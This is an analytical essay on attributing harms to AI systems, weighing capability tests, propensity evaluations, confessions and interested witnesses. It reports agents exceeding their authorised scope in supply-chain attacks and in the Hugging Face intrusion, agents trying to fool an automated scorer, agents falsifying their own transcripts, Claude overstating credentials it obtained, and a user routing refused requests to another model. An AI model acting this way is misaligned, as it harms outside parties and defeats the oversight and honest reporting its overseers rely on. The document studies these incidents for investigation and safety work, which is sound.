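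The chikungunya case also shows how account records can fail. When Anthropic investigated the blocked request, it found that such a request would normally have gone through a platform that served dozens of researchers. The platform used a service with zero data retention, meaning the provider doesn't keep the content of requests. Anthropic could see some of the developers' work on the platform because they used other accounts for it. The developers had also programmed the platform to use a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. If the research had led to something dangerous, Anthropic's records might have shown the harmless help and the competitor's records the rest, assuming either company had kept any. After Anthropic banned the accounts, the operator returned within days.

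If a chikungunya outbreak began near one of these laboratories, the account records would be weak evidence that it was unnatural. Chikungunya circulates naturally, as Anthropic points out, and laboratories often study the diseases that threaten the people around them. The records would exist whether the outbreak was natural or not, so their likelihood ratio on that question would be close to 1. They would become strong evidence if the patients' virus carried an unusual set of changes that also appeared in the project's files.

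Some accounts of the report claim more than Anthropic does. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before publication and described the users as "state-sponsored biological weapons developers". The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* states that researchers used the models to develop such weapons. Weber may have good reasons for his view, but the published cases do not establish it. Anthropic says the cases are not evidence of an imminent biological threat.

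### Has an AI carried out a biological attack?

As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have publicly attributed a biological attack to an autonomous AI. None of Anthropic's cases involved an attack, and people chose the projects and directed the work. According to The New York Times, earlier examples of biological misuse had generally come from research settings rather than the real world.

The lack of a public attribution is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it can be hard to show that an outbreak was unnatural. But unlike in a cyberattack, an AI system acting on its own would need somebody to make and handle physical material, probably a synthesis company, a hired laboratory or an unwitting assistant. Those people would have orders, invoices and memories that the system could not erase as easily as a log on a computer it controlled.

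## Forecasts and capability tests as evidence

Logs, invoices and witnesses provide evidence about the event under investigation. When they are missing or slow to arrive, officials may have only a test of what a model can do or a forecast of what it might do. Tests and forecasts describe the model, and they would exist whether or not it was involved in the event.

### Could, would and did

Attributing an act to a model means claiming that the model did it. People often confuse this claim about conduct with two others, that the model could do it (capability) and that it tends to do it when it gets the chance (propensity).

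The probability that a model did something is never higher than the probability that it could have. Suppose there is a 30% chance that model X can break into a network as well defended as the victim's, and a 10% chance that it was the culprit if it can. The probability that X did it is then 3%. If new tests raise the first figure to 95%, the probability that X did it rises to 9.5%, and even proof that X has this ability would raise it only to 10%.

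In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published results from a test on Zero Energy, a simulated company network it had built with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the network's research section in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

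At the time, an attack had disabled some online services of the UK's Department for Work and Pensions for days. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* calls it an AI-powered hack and mentions people wondering whether AI was the common thread in recent incidents. The government had not yet said who was responsible, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The test result is almost no evidence on that question. GPT-6.2 Astra would have solved Zero Energy whether or not somebody had used it against the department, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The result is also equally consistent with the attacker having used GPT-6 Astra. It does show that a sophisticated intrusion no longer implies a skilled human team, so investigators should consider more suspects.

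Sol's failure does not reliably rule it out as the source of a similarly difficult attack, because the test did not measure the most each model could do. AISI warned that better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human guide could all improve the results. But the test was also easier than a real attack in some respects, because it had no human defenders and a mistake in the network's router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result did not prove AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation.

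### The supply-chain simulations

In a supply-chain attack, someone plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026), AISI's September 2026 report, describes tests of how often models would try this without permission. AISI ran each of 100 scenarios five times. An agent had to solve a hacking exercise against named targets. It received a summary of earlier attempts, all of which had failed, and internet access that seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated the response to every command, so the agent could not reach a real system.

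Some agents picked an open-source project outside the exercise, wrote malicious code for it, created a false identity and tried to persuade the project's maintainer to accept the code. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver the code in 29.2% of runs, Sol in 6.3%, and an older model, GPT-5.5, in none.

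Suppose that a real attack of this kind occurs, that Astra and Sol are the only suspects, and that operators have run them equally often in similar situations. The probability that Astra was responsible is 29.2/(29.2 + 6.3), or about 82%. If operators had run Sol ten times as often as Astra, the probability would fall to 29.2/(29.2 + 63), or about 32%. The probability therefore depends on how much people use each model as well as on the test results, and usually only the providers know how much each model is used.

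Attribution depends just as much on which systems are considered. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) used the same evaluation on eight models, five from Anthropic and three from OpenAI. The last column below assumes that one of the eight was responsible and that all were used equally.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Probability that it was responsible |
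|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | 55% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 30% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | 7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 6% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |

Astra is still about 82% likely to be responsible if Sol is the only other candidate, but it is no longer the most likely candidate when all eight models are considered.

A zero in the table does not show that a model would never attack. A model that attacks once in 10,000 runs has a 95% chance of getting through 500 test runs without attacking, but would attack about 100 times in a million runs. The newer Anthropic models also recognised much more often that the exercise might be a test of their behaviour, and may have held back for that reason.

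### Why the test conditions matter

AISI switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, separate programs designed to block such attacks, which would normally be on for customers. AISI also chose scenarios likely to provoke the behaviour, so the rates don't apply to ordinary use. But some runs ended before the agent got past an obstacle such as a CAPTCHA, and more time might have produced more attacks.

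Small changes to the instructions had large effects. In the ten scenarios that had provoked Astra most often in early testing, it tried to deliver malicious code in 26 of 50 runs. When the researchers added a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it tried this in 4 of 49. An investigator who wants to apply the test to a real incident therefore needs to know what instructions the operator gave the agent.

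The greatest difficulty is that Astra often suspected it was in a simulation. In 89% of runs, it stated that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for Sol. If Astra attacked partly because it thought nobody would be hurt, its attack rate in the real world would be lower. If that rate were a quarter of the simulated one (an invented figure) and Sol's stayed the same, the probability that Astra was responsible in the two-suspect case would fall from 82% to 54%.

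But the suspicion may have been an excuse. Astra dismissed one string as fake because it counted 63 characters instead of 64, but the string had 64. Souly and colleagues think awareness of the simulation may explain some of Astra's attacks, but they could not tell how many.

OpenAI's own tests ranked the two models in the opposite order. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI as saying that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. Putting those rates into the formula would rule out Astra as the system responsible. Both sets of results may be accurate, since a model can stay within its limits on one kind of task and exceed them on another. Investigators should weight a propensity test by how closely its conditions resemble those of the incident.

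Asking a model what it would do is even less reliable. AISI edited the notes Mythos 5 was working from to make it increasingly clear that a maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With 16 such edits, Mythos 5 generally answered, when asked, that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every sample. It still did so in 3 of 25 samples after the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK".

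### From propensity to conduct

The models' habits in the simulations may be more useful evidence than their attack rates. In the ten most provocative scenarios, Astra asked its operator for permission to take a specific action in about four fifths of runs. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. A request for permission in an attacking agent's transcript would therefore be strong evidence that the agent was Astra. Without one, the 82% probability that Astra was responsible in the two-suspect case would fall to about 45%, because Astra omits the request in 18% of runs and Sol omits it in all of them. This assumes that Astra asks just as often in runs where it attacks, which AISI did not report. The victim would not see the request, so investigators would need the operator's records.

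An incident at UK AISI in July 2026 provides an example of evidence of conduct. The institute discovered that agents in its own cyber evaluations had acted against people and organisations outside the tests. It read the records of all 122 runs and found 19 unauthorised actions in ten of them. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and Sol took two, both in the same run. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer.

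That attribution did not require a propensity test, but the incident offers a rough check on one. Mythos 5 exceeded its limits in nine of its 43 runs and Sol in one of its 35, a ratio of about seven to one. In the simulations, it was nearly nine to one. The agreement is encouraging but weak evidence that the test predicts real behaviour, because AISI based the simulations on the incident, the simulation figures cover only the most serious kind of action, and the incident ratio would have halved if Sol had exceeded its limits in one more run.

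### The trial of novices in a laboratory

In biology, the claim at issue is usually about uplift. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model was outperforming 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities (METR, 2026). The test assessed the model's answers but not whether a beginner could use them in a laboratory.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help novices with laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet and leading language models without safety classifiers (77 people). Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together resembled producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff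 who assessed the results did not know which group had produced them.

The main measure was completion of the three core tasks. Four people with the models completed them (5.2%), as did five without the models (6.6%). These successes were too few to estimate the size of any effect precisely. The data are consistent with a success rate with the models between about a quarter of the rate without them and 2.6 times that rate.

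Hong and colleagues then combined all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that access to language models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. Under their model, the true figure has a 95% probability of lying between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval).

Suppose somebody had completed such a task with a model's help. The simple formula for the probability of causation reduces to 1 − 1/*R*, where *R* is the ratio of success rates. It gives 30% at a ratio of 1.42 and 62% at the top of the interval. At the bottom, where the models lower the success rate, it gives a negative number, so the guaranteed minimum is zero. Because these values fall on both sides of 50%, the trial cannot support a finding that the model probably made the difference, or that it probably didn't.

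A real project would require many tasks in succession, which makes the uncertainty much larger. If three independent tasks each had a ratio of 1.42, the ratio for completing all three would be 2.9. If each task's ratio were instead at the low or high end of the interval, the combined ratio would be 0.4 or 18.

The choice of test also matters. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues found that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them on biology tasks done on a computer. Putting that figure into the formula would give 76%, but that result would apply to getting computer tasks right and should not be used for someone accused of growing a virus.

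### Why the novices failed

Many biologists think beginners struggle because laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill learned by doing a task or watching others do it. Staff at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND, a research institute, later analysed the participants' conversations with the models. According to the summary in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, the models frequently gave incorrect advice, which suggests that a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told the Hindustan Times, in *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

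The 30% from the formula may also be too low, because a model's bad advice may have caused some participants to fail who would have succeeded alone.

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier to building biological weapons. They discuss a Norwegian ultranationalist who taught himself the complex chemistry needed to make an explosive. In conversations with three models from 2024, they also received guidance they judged accurate for recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. They conclude that models can already guide a motivated person towards a biological weapon.

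The trial gives this argument some support. More than half of the internet-only group succeeded at growing cells, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard for people without a mentor. If incorrect advice caused much of the remaining difficulty, a more accurate model could remove that part even if users' manual skills did not improve. Results from mid-2025 models may therefore be weak evidence about later models.

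However, nobody in Brent and McKelvey's study carried out the instructions, and the models in the trial were also supposed to provide accurate text. People know about the Norwegian case because the man succeeded. He also did it without a language model, which complicates attribution. If determined amateurs can acquire the skills by themselves, the success rate without a model is higher than the tacit-knowledge view suggests, and it is harder to show that a model was necessary in any one case.

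### What "cannot rule out" means

Developers classify their models by the harm the models might make possible. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its framework. By September, Astra had broken out of a web browser's sandbox to run commands on the computer underneath, and had combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to gain full control of it. OpenAI concluded from this additional evidence that Astra met the threshold.

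The August statement described the limits of OpenAI's knowledge and did not give a probability. If, hypothetically, a developer used the phrase whenever the chance exceeded 5%, it would describe a model at 6% and a model at 90% in the same way. The phrase also depends on how much testing has been done, since a developer that has run no tests cannot rule out anything.

That is acceptable when the phrase serves its purpose of triggering safeguards before the answer is known. But when an investigator uses it in a briefing, "OpenAI cannot rule out that Astra is capable of this" can easily become "Astra may have done this", which needs evidence about the event. The September classification is a much firmer claim, but it is still only about capability.

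A claim that a danger cannot be ruled out is also very hard to refute. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google strengthened their safeguards because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background to develop biological weapons. The laboratory trial then found no significant benefit to novices. But its results were compatible with a substantial benefit, so the developers could have made the same claim after the trial was published.

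### Forecasts that nobody can check in time

Some forecasts can be confirmed only by the catastrophe they predict. Suppose an adviser warns that leaving a model on sale will lead to a deliberate outbreak within two years. If officials wait for proof, they will get it only after people have fallen ill. If they withdraw the model and no outbreak follows, they will not learn whether they prevented one. The case for precaution is that the lack of confirmation is not evidence against the forecast, because even a correct forecast would be unconfirmed until the outbreak.

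Critics reply that this reasoning can justify anything. Someone else could warn that withdrawing the model will delay a vaccine and allow a natural pandemic to kill millions, and nobody could check that in time either. They add that no outcome would prove the adviser wrong. If two years pass without an outbreak, the adviser can credit the withdrawal or, if the model was never withdrawn, say the outbreak is still coming.

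The objection is right about forecasts that offer only a possibility and a frightening outcome, but officials need not ignore every forecast they can't check directly. They can demand four things from the forecaster, the first of which is the probability of the outcome under each choice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an outbreak is 1% if the model stays on sale and 0.8% if it is withdrawn, and that an outbreak would do 10,000 units of harm. Withdrawal would then avert 20 units on average, which is worthwhile if withdrawal itself does 15 units of harm. If the second probability were 0.9%, withdrawal would avert only 10 units and would not be worthwhile. Officials can't distinguish these two cases from a warning that the model "could" cause an outbreak.

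The forecaster should also have a track record on similar questions. Experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of the model users in the laboratory trial and 12% of the others would complete the core tasks. That would have been about 21 and nine people, but the actual numbers were four and five. The predicted figures implied a 56% probability of causation for a success with a model, enough to satisfy a civil court's balance of probabilities if the formula's assumptions held. Forecasts can also underestimate models, as when AISI wrongly predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. Neither of these is a good record, and even a good record in one field should not earn much trust in the other.

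Researchers can partly test a forecast of catastrophe before any harm occurs if the forecaster ties it to an intermediate result, such as the outcome of a trial. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports a forecast of this kind. Its forecasters would expect a human-caused outbreak to be twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found that language models made novices five times as successful. The link between the trial result and an outbreak would still be a guess, but if novices did about as well with the models as without them, the forecasters would lose their stated reason for alarm. The institute also found that forecasts of biological risk moved closer together once participants had seen the trial results and one another's answers. This agreement doesn't show that the forecasts are accurate, because people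 who have read the same material can easily agree on the wrong number.

Finally, any action based on such a forecast should have an expiry date and lapse then unless new evidence supports it. This stops the adviser from extending a restriction indefinitely by repeating the original warning. The date has to allow enough time for the check. The laboratory trial lasted eight weeks and its results appeared six months after it ended, so a 30-day restriction that depended on a similar trial would lapse long before the results appeared. A restriction of nine or ten months would be more sensible, and whoever imposes it should write down at the start what result would justify renewing it.

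## Conflicting accounts and interested witnesses

A forecaster whose warning proves wrong may lose some credibility. People who describe an incident that has already happened often have more at stake, and each has usually seen only part of it. After an AI system does harm, officials may hear from any of these witnesses:

| Witness | What it can observe | What could bias its account |
|---|---|---|
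| Developer | The model, its logs and earlier test results | Fear of lawsuits and lost customers, or a wish to show how capable the model is |
| Victim | Damage and traces on its own systems | A claim for compensation, or a wish to make weak defences look like a formidable attack |
| Rival developer | Similar attacks on its own service | New customers if the accused model is withdrawn |
| Government | Intercepted messages, and records it can compel others to hand over | A wish to blame a hostile state, protect its informants or hide its own failures |
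| Outside evaluator | Whatever the developer lets it examine | The need for access next time |
| The AI system | The text in its own session, including messages from other agents | Its training, its instructions and the wording of the question |

A statement from an interested witness can still be true. Its weight as evidence depends partly on how likely the witness would be to say the same thing if it were false, which is one of the two probabilities in the likelihood ratio.

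### Statements against interest

A statement that harms the person making it usually counts for more, because people rarely lie in ways that harm themselves. In an invented example, suppose a developer would admit responsibility 30% of the time if its agents had carried out an attack and 0.1% of the time if they had not. An admission then has a likelihood ratio of 300 and raises a prior probability of 1% to 75%. A denial is much weaker evidence. A guilty developer would deny responsibility 70% of the time and an innocent one 99.9% of the time, so a denial lowers a prior of 50% only to 41%.

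OpenAI's announcement that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face was a statement of this kind, and the victim's records supported it. Other admissions may deserve less weight. The speaker may be sincere but wrong. If 5% of innocent developers would misread their logs and admit to an attack, the ratio in the example falls from 300 to 6. A developer can also benefit from admitting that it lost control of its agents, because the admission advertises what they can do.

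A confession may also come with a claim that limits the damage, such as OpenAI's statement that a prototype it has since withdrawn did most of the work. Such a claim may well be true, but the admission doesn't make it more credible.

### Two reports from one source

Suppose investigators give a model a 20% chance of being behind an attack. Two security firms then blame the model, each in a report with a likelihood ratio of 4. If the firms worked from separate evidence, the ratios multiply to 16 and the probability rises to 80%. If both firms read the same log, the second report adds nothing, so the ratio stays at 4 and the probability rises only to 50%.

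Many cases fall between these two. Suppose each firm, working alone, would blame the model 80% of the time if it was responsible and 20% of the time if it was not. Suppose also that there is an even chance the second firm copied the first. Once the first firm has blamed the model, the second will agree 90% of the time if the model was responsible and 60% of the time if it was not, so the second report has a ratio of only 1.5. Together the reports have a ratio of 6, which gives a probability of 60%.

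To find out which case applies, investigators have to trace each witness's claim back to somebody who observed something directly. American intelligence agencies did this badly before the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

### Curveball

In early 2000, US agencies began to hear about an Iraqi chemical engineer, later code-named Curveball, who claimed that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories. He was talking to a foreign intelligence service, which would not let the Americans question him but shared its notes with the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). By September 2001, the DIA had circulated almost 100 reports from him. Earlier US estimates had said that Iraq could have biological weapons, but in October 2002 a joint estimate by the agencies stated with high confidence that it had them.

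After the invasion, investigators found no evidence of the laboratories, and in May 2004 the CIA formally declared Curveball's reporting a fabrication. President Bush had already set up a commission led by former senator Charles Robb and judge Laurence Silberman. According to the Arms Control Association, the commission called the intelligence agencies "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons.

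The commission found that the DIA's human intelligence service had never tried to establish whether Curveball was truthful. Its officials saw their job as passing reports on, and left validation to the analysts who read them. But the analysts could judge only whether his story was plausible and consistent. The October estimate called him "credible", which apparently meant that his account was technically plausible, though most readers would have taken it as a judgement of his honesty.

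The estimate also cited multiple sources, which concealed how much it depended on him. Three other people had supplied one report each. DIA officers had already declared one of the three a fabricator but forgot to recall his report, so it went into the estimate. Another retracted his claim in October 2003.

A hundred reports from one man are not independent evidence. An analyst who treated them as independent and gave each a likelihood ratio of just 1.1 would calculate a combined ratio of nearly 14,000. Suppose instead that a man in Curveball's position would tell this story 80% of the time if the laboratories existed and 10% of the time if they did not. His story then has a likelihood ratio of 8, and repeating it doesn't change the ratio unless he adds details that somebody can check.

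Several people had doubts about Curveball before the war. The foreign intelligence service that handled him had said he spoke no English, but an American official who met him in May 2000 found that he spoke it very well and had a hangover. In 2002 a second foreign service was inclined to believe much of his account but thought some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators. That autumn, according to a CIA division chief, a representative of the handling service told the chief privately that Curveball might be inventing things and that the service would deny this if asked. The private warning deserved more weight than the service's official endorsement because it embarrassed the service that gave it.

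At a CIA meeting in December 2002, an officer objected that Curveball's information had improved suspiciously over time, then dwindled once he had the right to stay in his new country. An analyst replied that the information was detailed, accurate and corroborated, and her view prevailed. Nobody told Secretary of State Colin Powell about the doubts before he presented Curveball's claims to the United Nations in February 2003.

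Some of the corroboration may never have existed. A CIA memorandum written after the December meeting said that American contractors had replicated the design Curveball described, and gave this as a reason to believe him. The Federation of American Scientists reports that Milton Leitenberg, an arms control expert, later investigated and concluded that nobody had built a replica and that apparently only drawings had been prepared. If he is right, the claimed replication only repeated Curveball's account and did not independently support it.

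Curveball's influence spread even to subjects on which he claimed no inside knowledge, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*. The New York Sun's *Libya May Be Hiding Germs, Chemicals, Report Warns* quotes the commission as saying that the CIA's post-war inquiries found no evidence that any organisation was directing him. This weighs against the suspicion of an organised deception, perhaps by Iraqi exiles who wanted a war.

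### Anthropic's account of GTG-1002

The public had a similar problem of access in November 2025, when almost everything it knew about an alleged AI espionage campaign came from one company, Anthropic. According to the company's report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002, had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It estimated that Claude carried out 80–90% of the tactical work on its own, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

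Anthropic published 13 pages, including a diagram of the attackers' system and two examples of how they divided the work. It did not publish indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as network addresses, that would let other companies look for the same intruder. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* quotes security researcher Kevin Beaumont, who complained about the omission and said the techniques were all off-the-shelf. One consultant, quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, dismissed the report as "90% Flex 10% Value". Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic with disclosing the campaign but asked how often people had intervened and which tasks AI had really accelerated. BleepingComputer asked Anthropic for technical information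 and got no answer.

Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others with which it has information-sharing agreements. Those recipients and the victims could check the account against their own logs. If one of them publicly stated what it found, that would be independent corroboration, unlike another article summarising Anthropic's report, which might also introduce errors. CyberScoop's article, for example, opens by saying that the group used Claude to breach at least 30 organisations, but Anthropic had said that the group targeted about 30 and got into a handful.

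The critics also shared a source. Both heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* and Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) reported doubts about how autonomous the attack had been, but researchers who had read only Anthropic's 13-page report had no independent evidence about the attack. They could show that Anthropic had not proved its case in public, but not that the case was wrong.

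Some of Anthropic's claims also require more trust than others. Anthropic was very well placed to know that somebody had used Claude to attack computer systems, because it had the usage records. Admitting this was partly against its interest, though doing so also publicized what Claude could do.

The figure of 80–90% is less certain because it depends on what counts as work. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes, so the human share of the time was at most 14%. That share leaves out the time people spent beforehand building the software that organised the attack. Klein called building it the hardest part. If, hypothetically, this took as many hours as Claude later spent attacking, people did at least half the work.

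The link to the Chinese state was the hardest claim for outsiders to assess. Klein cited infrastructure and behaviour that overlapped with earlier Chinese groups, targets that would interest China's Ministry of State Security, and operators who worked from nine to six and took weekends and a Chinese holiday off. He said there was more evidence he could not disclose. Office hours alone would fit many employers in the same time zone, and an impostor could copy them. Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would use a closely monitored American model when it could use a private one. She suggested the attackers might have wanted to be seen, which would make the visible clues harder to interpret.

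### The METR and Redwood review

Outsiders got a much closer look at the Hugging Face intrusion. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff and one researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They examined more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted on an improvised message board, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited written reasoning. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

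OpenAI set the period under review, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly everything the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI could remove any information that was not already public, and it limited the verbatim excerpts of agents' reasoning to 30. METR states that, except where its report says otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some judgement calls in the drafting, but it stands by its conclusions.

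The review changed the public account of how many agents were involved. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported that people had previously believed one or two agents were responsible, although Hugging Face had described a swarm of sandboxes in July. METR found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI's own report gave no number, but the company confirmed the figure of about 700.

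The other change concerned motive. Many accounts had described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers to the ExploitGym test. But *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) notes that the agents had found a way to produce answers for any task within four hours. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. Among 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 expressed interest in the scorer. However, 89 also expressed interest in solutions or in records of other agents' attempts, and the investigators had no time to check these classifications carefully.

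The conclusions depended heavily on which transcripts OpenAI supplied. The investigators first had about 80, which OpenAI had selected, and later about 285. To see how much was missing, they looked for the agents that had written 100 randomly chosen messages. Of the 15 messages that concerned the attack, they could find the author of only three. OpenAI then supplied a broader set, chosen by a simple search. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators found the exact action behind 93 and probably the right agent for another six. They did not discover that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts until they had this larger set.

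The agreed scope excluded some questions, including how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, and whether its planned remedies would. The investigators could not run the research prototype, and they did not check the claims in OpenAI's August report. That report drew partly on their findings, so agreement between the two accounts is not fully independent confirmation. The accounts also seem to differ on the number of GPT-5.6 Sol agents involved. METR estimated that about 5% of the attacking agents, or some 35, ran the model, while OpenAI's report singled out the actions of four. Both could be right if METR counted every agent that took part and OpenAI described only those that achieved something.

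One unusual limitation was that the investigators relied on one of the two models under investigation for most of their analysis. The three of them had far too much text to read, so they used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. In one episode, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless label. The analyst agent that summarised the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive, and a second analyst then suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved. METR noticed no outright lies from these analysts but could not rule them out.

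Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not publish the exact prompt it had given the agents. A reader commenting on the LessWrong post of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for restrictive terms and wanted investigators to have the access that the US National Transportation Safety Board gets after a plane crash. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has acknowledged that a full inquiry could take weeks or months, and that narrower reviews could establish the basic facts sooner.

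### What an AI says about its own conduct

An AI system's report of its own wrongdoing can be false. During the GTG-1002 campaign, Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work, and Anthropic reports that the attackers had to check its results. An investigator who found only Claude's summary might have counted a failed break-in as a successful one.

A confession in answer to an investigator's question may be weaker still, because models often go along with what a question implies. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model confesses 60% of the time when it carried out an attack and 20% of the time when it did not. A confession then has a likelihood ratio of 3, and a denial has a ratio of 0.5, which is too weak to clear the model. Asking 100 copies of the model the same leading question would not produce 100 independent confessions, since the copies share the same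 training and tendency to agree.

Even a confession that leads investigators to a hidden file doesn't prove that the confessing agent put the file there. The agents in the Hugging Face intrusion shared their discoveries on the message board, so hundreds of them could have described a break-in that one had carried out. The agents also confused their identities. METR found a message in which one agent admitted to accidentally impersonating another, and some agents later began signing their messages cryptographically.

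A model's written reasoning during a task can be better evidence than an explanation it gives afterwards. Some agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and then carried on. One justified this by writing that the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. The agents that tried to hide their cheating did so in the record of their actions and seemed unconcerned that a scorer might read their reasoning. METR suggests that this may be because OpenAI tries not to train models on their written reasoning. If a developer does penalise incriminating thoughts, their absence would be much weaker evidence that a model did nothing wrong.

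In this case, even the record of the agents' actions needed checking. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified tool calls, in which an agent appeared to run one command while a hidden process ran another or supplied a false result. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" printed "SPOOFTEST". All the examples METR found were small and obvious experiments, but skilful falsification would be harder to find. A victim's separate logs could still expose it.

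Sardianos and colleagues refuse to base causal claims on an AI's account of itself. That is sound for a full inquiry, but an official in an emergency can still act on a confession when the action would do little harm if the confession were false. If the prior probability that the system is responsible is 10%, and a confession is three times as likely if it is responsible as if it is not, the confession raises the probability to 25%, well above a 2% threshold for a pause.

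### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Once the accounts are in, investigators tend to pick a favourite explanation and collect support for it. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, developed the analysis of competing hypotheses to counter this habit. It compares every piece of evidence with every explanation and looks mainly for conflicts. Here is a simplified version for Curveball, using evidence from before the war:

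| Evidence | He worked in real mobile laboratories | The laboratories existed, but he never worked in one | There were no laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| His account was detailed and technically plausible | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Some buildings were where he said they were | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Satellite images showed a wall across the path he said the trailers used | Conflicts | Fits | Fits |
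| Years of searches had found no such laboratory | Conflicts | Conflicts | Fits |
| Another informant reported a transportable laboratory | Fits | Fits | Conflicts |

1. List the explanations, including unwelcome ones. The commission found no sign that analysts had considered that the searches failed because there was nothing to find.
2. List the evidence, including things that one would expect to find but has not.
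3. Work across each row and ask whether the item fits each explanation.
4. Set aside items that fit everything. The detail in Curveball's account impressed the analysts, but a well-informed liar could have supplied it too.
5. Compare the conflicts. The claim that he worked in real laboratories has two, and the other explanations have one each.
6. Remove important items one at a time. The last row depends on a single report from the informant who later retracted it. Without that report, nothing in the table conflicts with the explanation that there were no laboratories.
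7. Report the explanations that survive, and say what new evidence would change the ranking.

A fuller table would include Iraqi military documents about mobile fermentation, which UN inspectors had found and which count somewhat against the last explanation.

The method can't prevent analysts from explaining conflicts away. In the Curveball case, analysts speculated that the wall was a temporary structure built to fool satellites, and a CIA memorandum took the failed searches as a sign that the laboratories were well hidden. With those assumptions, every row fits the claim that Curveball was telling the truth. Anyone who needs such an assumption should write it into the explanation, because "the laboratories existed and Iraq built a false wall to hide them" is less probable at the outset than "the laboratories existed".

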